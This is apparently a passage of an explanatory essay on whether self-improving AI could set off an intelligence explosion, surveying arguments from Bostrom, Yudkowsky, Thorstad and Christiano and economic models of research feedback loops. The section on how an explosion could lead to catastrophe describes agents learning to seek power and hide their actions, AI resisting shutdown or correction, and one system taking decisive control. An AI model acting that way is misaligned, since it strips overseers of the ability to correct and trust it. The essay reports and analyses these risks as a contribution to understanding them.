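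The argument depends mostly on its last step. Chalmers supports it with the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 73rd successor would be a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Chalmers thinks Turing's ability to design machines was only a little greater than the average person's.

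Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the proportion will hold over dozens of generations. He adds that intelligence and design ability are different things, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. The first objection is harder to answer. The second matters less today because AI companies can train systems directly to do AI research.

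Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI spends effort on improving its own thinking, and the outcome depends on how much extra ability it gains to reinvest. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement makes possible 0.9 further improvements on average, the first one leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If each makes possible 1.1, the process keeps growing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI past the threshold of one would reach superintelligence in weeks or less. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes this claim as typical of the idea of a fast take-off.

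Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the returns staying above the threshold. He looked for evidence in the evolution of human ancestors, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs. Our ancestors' brains kept getting larger, which suggests that the benefits of extra brainpower kept outweighing its drawbacks. But those benefits were survival and children, and no early human could redesign their own brain, so this is only indirect evidence about AI. Yudkowsky didn't think he had settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down the returns it expects and which historical facts would prove it wrong. Researchers have since tried to measure those returns.

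Bostrom put the argument into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort the next unit of improvement takes. Once an AI does most of its own development, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence doubles at regular intervals, though these could be long. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel out, and intelligence rises by the same amount each month.

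To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that improvement becomes easier as the AI becomes more intelligent, so that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. Suppose human effort alone would double the AI's intelligence in 18 months, and the AI begins by contributing as much effort as the humans do. If its intelligence starts at 1, then after t months it is:

I(t) = 1 ÷ (2 × 2^(−t/18) − 1)

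In this model, intelligence doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must break down before then.

Bostrom defends the assumption of falling recalcitrance by citing Moore's law, the rough doubling of transistors per chip every two years. He supposes that AI systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort grew sharply. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace only by hiring more researchers and spending more money, so recalcitrance was rising. Thorstad is right about chips, so Moore's law no longer supports Bostrom's assumption and he loses his main historical evidence, but recalcitrance could still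 fall for AI software.

### How an explosion could lead to catastrophe

A rapid rise in intelligence wouldn't harm anyone by itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also have to show that one system or project would gain a lead that nobody could contest, and that nobody would have checked or corrected its goals by then.

Rapid growth can turn a small lead into a huge one. Suppose two projects follow Bostrom's formula, and one starts three months before the other. When the second project starts, the leader's AI is 28% more intelligent. When the leader has been running for 17 and a half months, its AI is seven times as intelligent as the other. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage", and thinks one project would probably gain it if take-off lasted days, months or even a few years. Rivals might also notice the leader's progress too late. *Modeling intelligence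 as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that self-improvement could be hard to detect at first because it might need few outside resources.

The lead would last only if the improvements stayed inside the project. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Such thefts would make it harder for one project to stay ahead, but Christiano doesn't find this reassuring, because if a careful company slowed down for safety, a thief could take its methods and race ahead. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

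The argument about goals rests on two claims by Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a superintelligence wouldn't automatically share human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many of the same things would be useful to systems with very different goals, including resources and not being switched off. For example, an AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody turned it off.

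In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect AI agents to have bad goals. Companies train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries many actions and the ones that earn a reward are strengthened. An agent that learns to get as much reward as it can may also learn to seek power and hide what it has done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

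If AI improves slowly, developers have many chances to find such problems in a weak system and try again. If it goes from the level of a good researcher to far beyond human ability in a month, they have hardly any. Tests of the weaker version may be a poor guide to how the stronger one behaves, and the stronger one may be able to stop developers from correcting it. On this account, a catastrophe could happen without unusual carelessness, because developers might need a year to find and fix a problem but have only a few weeks.

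A superintelligence would still need some way to overpower people. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that inventing new weapons or technologies takes physical experiments, and that intelligence can't make an experiment run faster. In Luuk's simulations, even a system that always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, and 9.4 when each test was fast. This gap mostly reflects the set-up, in which slow tests took 100 times as long as fast ones. But the argument is plausible, since a drug's long-term effects take time to appear. Luuk excludes attacks that happen entirely on computers, and cases where the AI only needs access to something destructive that people have already built. Much of AI research also happens on computers, so the need for physical experiments may limit what a superintelligence can do more than how quickly it appears.

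Thorstad thinks that doubts about the explosion weaken the whole argument. If AI improves slowly, rival projects have time to compete for power and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the world. A less powerful AI would also be less able to destroy humanity. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, whose argument gives AI systems powers such as hacking, money and influence, therefore has to explain how those would be enough. This is a fair challenge to any scenario in which AI seizes power, but a weaker one to scenarios in which institutions fail gradually and no system has to seize power.

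### Hanson and the many small innovations

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long exchange of blog posts about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. They debated it again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, without reaching agreement.

Hanson believes that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. A better car depends on better steel, batteries, software and roads, and no carmaker invents all of them. If AI is similar, a project that worked alone would soon fall behind others that bought, sold and copied one another's improvements. The whole economy might grow very quickly, but no single project would leave the rest of the world behind. This argument holds only if no single discovery, or small set of discoveries, is worth more than all the others combined.

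Yudkowsky replies that human brains produced all those small innovations and hardly changed in the process. Economic history is evidence of what happens when the same kind of mind accumulates better tools, but it may be much weaker evidence of what happens when the minds themselves improve. This limits Hanson's evidence, though Yudkowsky can't cite any past cases of self-improving minds either.

Events since 2008 don't clearly favour either man. Several companies have developed advanced AI at about the same time, using chips from the same suppliers and ideas that others had published, much as Hanson would expect. But training on large amounts of text has produced systems that can program, translate and answer medical questions, so a few general methods have mattered a great deal, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

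### A “slow” take-off that would still be fast

Christiano used to be the best-known defender of a slow take-off, but he meant something unusual by "slow". In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. AI Impacts gives a fuller definition, in which an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling, and so on.

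Christiano's slow take-off would be by far the fastest global growth in modern history. The world economy would double in four years, growing by about 19% a year. It now grows by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over 23 years.

Christiano thought that weaker AI systems would transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one. When a technology is valuable, many people work on it, and they usually produce a slightly worse version before a good one. If a company built an AI that could replace every scientist, its rivals would probably already have AI that could replace most scientists. People who expect a sudden leap have to explain why AI would skip those intermediate stages.

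The definition is flawed because it measures the economy instead of AI. Hospitals, factories and governments may take years to adopt a system that already exists in a laboratory. Critics point out that people could lose control of AI before economic growth speeds up at all. Yudkowsky expects something like this, and thinks growth could look fairly ordinary until the day AI kills everyone.

Other people use the same words for different speeds. Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in 18 months, Bostrom would call that moderate. Under Christiano's definition, we couldn't classify it until we knew what had happened to the economy beforehand.

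By September 2026, Christiano had become much more worried about a rapid explosion. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, he wrote that the evidence, though very uncertain, suggested that the feedback from automated research might be strong enough to cause one. He thought algorithms could improve more in the six months after AI research was fully automated than they had in the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expected this to produce superintelligence, and thought full automation could take from several months to several years.

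He put the risk of irreversibly losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. Constantin reports that two months later he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. He was partly responding to hundreds of new mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

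If superintelligence did arrive that soon and the economy then doubled within a year, Christiano's old forecast would be wrong, because no four-year doubling would have come first. His reasons for expecting intermediate stages might still have been partly right, since companies had been selling increasingly capable AI for years by then, and the warnings of 2026 drew on experience with those systems.

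### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

Some of Thorstad's objections apply to every version of the argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater than ours.

Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to world population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population grew very quickly for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But growth then slowed, and Thorstad cites projections that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He thinks anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence.

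Discoveries also tend to become harder to make. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, drug companies developed more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but by the 2000s they developed fewer than one. AI that replaced human researchers would still face the harder discoveries that remain, so even a small decline in returns could become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

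*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, accepts that returns to research diminish and compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Software has probably improved faster, and in the paper's model this is enough for progress to accelerate even if companies get no more computing power. However, the paper measures effort by the number of human researchers. If some of the past gains came from giving those researchers more computers for experiments, the comparison overstates how useful extra researchers are.

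A single bottleneck can also limit how much a process speeds up. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the process becomes only ten times faster. New chips need factories, minerals and electricity, and Thorstad doubts that the production of all three could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He adds that transistors are already close to the size of atoms, so some physical limits can't be far away.

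His last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

This objection depends on the choice of scale. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than an opponent's is expected to score about ten times as much. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its expected score to its original opponent's grows tenfold each time. Because nobody has an agreed scale for intelligence in general, Thorstad can fairly ask what "a thousand times as intelligent" means, but he also can't show that progress in intelligence has been linear. The danger may not depend on such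 a large multiple anyway, since an AI that could outwit every government and security team might be far less than a thousand times as intelligent as a person on any reasonable scale.

### Days, or a year or two

Someone can agree with most of Thorstad's case and still expect changes that governments would struggle to keep up with. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In his example of a bottleneck, work becomes ten times faster. At that speed, superintelligence would not arrive within days, but researchers could make a decade's progress in a year.

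Rapid change may not require AI to improve itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argues that once AI can do much of the work of human researchers, the world could make about a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even if the self-improvement loop doesn't work, computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now. The claim depends on AI being able to do research in many fields, so Luuk's point about slow experiments is a reason for caution.

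A take-off within a year or two would be less dangerous in some ways than one within days. Companies could test several generations of AI, rivals could catch up and governments could pass emergency laws. But laws often take more than a year or two to draft, and a treaty between rival countries usually takes much longer. Strong evidence against a take-off within days should therefore make people less worried about one lab secretly taking over the world in a week, but it should not make them equally confident that society would have time to prepare.

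### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 people published a warning about an explosion of this slower kind. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto et al., 2026) argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The group includes Hinton, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

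Their argument relies less than Good's on a single brilliant machine. Once a company has built an AI that can do AI research, it can copy it. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and every copy would improve whenever the company trained a better model. A Chinese news report by Dong Jing, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, describes the paper's illustrative calculation. If companies fully automated AI research and the returns to research effort stayed similar to past estimates, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

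Chan and colleagues also treat leads differently from Bostrom. They warn that an explosion could make a modest lead decisive, and that even the prospect of this could provoke an international conflict. A government might attack a rival's data centres because it was afraid to wait, so the belief that an explosion was coming could do enormous damage even if it were false. They also warn that one company or branch of government could use a decisive lead to escape the checks on its power, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

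According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the group accepts in its paper that shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent an explosion. Thorstad raises much the same obstacles. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely these obstacles are to stop the process, and whether governments should prepare before anyone knows. The signatures matter because some signatories can see unpublished results at the leading companies, although some also work for companies that benefit when the public believes their technology is about to become extremely powerful.

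Others are less convinced that it will happen soon. In an interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord thought that AI capable of transforming the world was probably a decade away, though he still found an explosion credible (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a wider split over AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as the beginning of Good's feedback loop. Others think it is more like the arrival of spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which helped people work faster but left them in charge.

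Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, since a language model doesn't rewrite itself as a whole. Instead, people build a series of loops that each improve one part of the system, and each loop needs a signal to replace human judgment about what counts as better. Such signals work well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but Salvaggio thinks they work much less well for deciding which questions are worth asking. Many AI agents with the same training may also keep returning to the same ideas and reinforcing them.

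Salvaggio supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the tools for an experiment but were bad at responding to feedback and recognising when an approach had failed. Supporters of the explosion argument can reply, as Salvaggio anticipates, that nobody thought those models could already improve themselves unaided.

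The argument doesn't really need a single "self". Good wrote about machines that design other machines, and the September paper is about a whole company's research. Experiments can also give AI researchers new information from outside, which the howling microphone never gets. Salvaggio's point about judgment is more serious, because if people still had to choose the research questions and recognise dead ends, they would become the bottleneck in Thorstad's example. If that work took a tenth of the time that research takes today, automating everything else could make progress at most ten times as fast.

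## Under what conditions would self-improving AI speed up or stall?

AI systems can help to build better AI without setting off an explosion. Engineers have used computers to design faster computers for decades, and chips improved at a fairly steady rate. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next ones come faster or slower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition that AI companies could try to measure. Because people define "recursive self-improvement" in many ways, the paper focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and all other outside inputs stop growing.

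### Two feedback loops and a threshold

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700.

Earlier algorithmic discoveries affect the search for new ones directly, by giving researchers better tools but leaving fewer easy discoveries to make. They also affect it through AI, because better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this second route the core feedback loop.

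They describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. To get the strength of the core loop, they multiply the elasticities along it, and then they add the direct effect:

total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on new improvements)

Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up new improvements by 0.3%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.6. The total elasticity is 1.2 if the direct effect is also 0.6, but 0.8 if the direct effect is only 0.2.

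When the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms get better, and progress stalls. When it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When it is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

With a total elasticity of 1.2, doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies the improvement that researchers make each month by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as large an improvement, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.87, times as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10.4 and the third about 9.1. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months (just under eight years). With a total elasticity of 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

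| Total elasticity | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 36 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 32 months | 5.8 years |

The three paths look similar at first. After three doublings, the accelerating path is only four months ahead of the exponential one, a gap that ordinary errors in measuring AI progress could easily hide. The timing also depends heavily on the starting speed. If automated research had already cut the first doubling to one month, the same elasticity of 1.2 would complete the whole series of doublings in under eight months.

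The elasticities will also change along the way, so an elasticity above 1 today means only that progress is accelerating today.

Economists have found that the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which reflects the diminishing returns that Thorstad emphasises. For AI to accelerate without outside help, the core loop has to make up the difference, and full automation doesn't guarantee that it will.

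### Could better software be enough?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a more favourable case for acceleration in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do all the work of AI researchers and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so all progress must come from software. Their definition of software includes algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

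Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the entire infinite series of doublings would be over eight months after the start. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling requires.

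Eth and Davidson summarise this balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is instead 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Governments could therefore have very little time to respond even if progress eventually stalls.

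Eth and Davidson use estimates of r from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, because efficiency has typically grown by 28% a year while the number of people working on it has grown by about 7%. They then raise the figures to allow for improvements that efficiency measures miss, such as new abilities. Their best guess is that r for AI software is between about 1 and 4.

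These figures make acceleration plausible, but they come from different fields and don't fit together well. The image-recognition estimate describes how efficiently developers can train a system, while the example with papers depends on how efficiently they can run one. The upward adjustments are also educated guesses, and each could double the result.

Eventually r must fall, because a fixed set of chips can't keep becoming more intelligent forever. Eth and Davidson think the limit could be far above human level. They note that a human brain may perform around 10^24 calculations between birth and productive adulthood, while by 2025 developers were already using close to 10^26 to train their largest models. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, training could become at least a hundred times more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of comparison with the brain,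 and it doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

### When research runs short of something else

A strong feedback loop can weaken if research runs short of something AI can't supply. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow progress.

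In AI research, one such task may be human judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing. Another possible bottleneck is experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Running automated researchers and training the next model also take computing power.

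Good data may run short too. Some researchers believe that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering bad text out of a training set probably gives only a one-time boost. But companies also create practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI might help produce more of them. Other researchers think that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, in which case a shortage of data would matter less.

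How much a shortage matters depends on whether other inputs can replace the scarce one. A researcher with few computers might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists call inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't, as with lorries and drivers.

They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In a simple model where researchers and computing power start out equally important, if AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100 while computing power stays the same, total research effort rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no number of additional researchers could more than double it.

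Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if researchers and computing power are substitutes, automated research can cause an explosion, provided the returns to research are high enough. If they are complements, it can do so only if the direct effect of existing algorithms is above 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

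One analysis tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, they were probably able to use it in place of people. In this version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes.

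Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs because a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. Each such experiment became more expensive over the decade, since models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. With this change, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

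How well people and computers substitute for each other depends on whether small experiments are informative enough, and the data are too weak to settle that. Averaging the two results to get a moderate answer would therefore be a mistake. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no figures for research computing by company, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. An error in the ratio itself would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, as it may well have, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second.

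Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think small experiments will be enough. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models. Eth and Davidson concede that experiments may have to grow as models do. Researchers might learn little from a test on a model the size of GPT-3 about a system many generations ahead of it.

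### Gains that need bigger computers

An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference. The total was still less than a hundredfold when they included other people's estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

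Most of the missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, at different sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing budget typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated that the switch to Transformers made training about 350 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7, which also depended on scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

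Forecasters often model an AI's capability as A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Under this rule, automated researchers could keep improving AI on a fixed set of chips. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative in which capability is T times whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until T also increases. If the real world is anything like this, a software-only explosion could stall because better algorithms would stop helping without more chips.

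Researchers can also overlook good algorithms when they experiment at small scale, because an algorithm that will be far better on a huge training run may look ordinary, or even worse than its rivals, on a small one. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 gives Eth and Davidson only limited support, because it is easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger size than to notice that an unpromising design will eventually overtake it.

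The experiments are too limited to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the finding shows "conclusively" that the simple multiplication rule is wrong. For their comparison, Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and extrapolated to models with billions. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and might have got more out of LSTMs with similar effort. Their study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

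Algorithms might have developed differently if chips had been scarce. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale rather than the best ones for a fixed amount of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find gains that people never looked for.

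### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Acceleration may also be temporary, because AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the run needs 55% of the original computing power. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, the run still needs just over 50%. Progress would be rapid at first and then stall, unless AI also became able to improve the second process.

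Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program uses only half of a chip's capacity, engineers can double its speed at most.

METR saw quickly diminishing returns when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but roughly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors were more expensive at first, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple-pickers who quickly clear the low branches. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they give little idea of how soon better agents would find the harder improvements.

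An AI can also get better at its work without getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving agents, makes this distinction. An agent may use a fixed procedure to produce a series of better successors. The core feedback loop requires the procedure itself to improve, and the successors' higher scores don't show that it has.

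Conversely, AI might become extremely good at AI research while improving much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. Narrow progress is easiest where a computer can check the answer. A company might therefore have an AI that writes training code far better than any person but still can't run a business or judge which scientific questions matter.

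For broad capabilities to accelerate too, enough of each algorithmic improvement must carry over to them. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, but for every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3%. The elasticity for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms would improve faster and faster while progress in the abilities most people care about slowed.

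This gap might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### When profits buy more chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of computing power. In practice, companies can sell a better AI, use the money to buy more chips and data, and train an even better one. This economic feedback could relieve the bottlenecks that would otherwise stop a software-only loop.

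In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be on its own. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a version of their own condition, in which the contributions must again add up to more than 1. For example, if the core loop contributed 0.7, extra training compute and data 0.25, and extra experiments and AI researchers 0.15, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate, even though it would have stalled with software alone.

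In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and does just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Sceptics, however, expect some tasks to stay hard to automate and cause a bottleneck.

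Economic feedback is slower than software feedback because companies have to build factories, data centres and power stations. But it can begin before AI transforms the whole economy. A company can already use its revenue to buy more chips, though AI companies still pay for much of their research with investors' money. Investors can therefore strengthen this feedback for years before customers pay for it, or suddenly cut it off if they lose confidence.

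### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their basic condition, without the economic loops, so that they can fill in numbers from published data:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

To estimate the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort, measured by the number of staff and the supply of chips, has grown at about the same rate, so they take the return to be 1.

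They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, doubling the computing power used in training added about 4.5 points, or 6.5 in the units of their formula. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

The remaining number is how much each extra point increases research effort. This increase must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the three numbers to multiply to more than 1. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its total research effort by more than about 15%.

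Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues use a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). A gain of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold rise in productivity.

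With these numbers, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.56, well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

The true figure might be well below 9%. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them. The staff were also describing only their own productivity, and research depends on experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour is a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point. The comparison also mixes two models, because the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

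However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity rose by only 10% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came during the last eight, the recent rate would be more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, and observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

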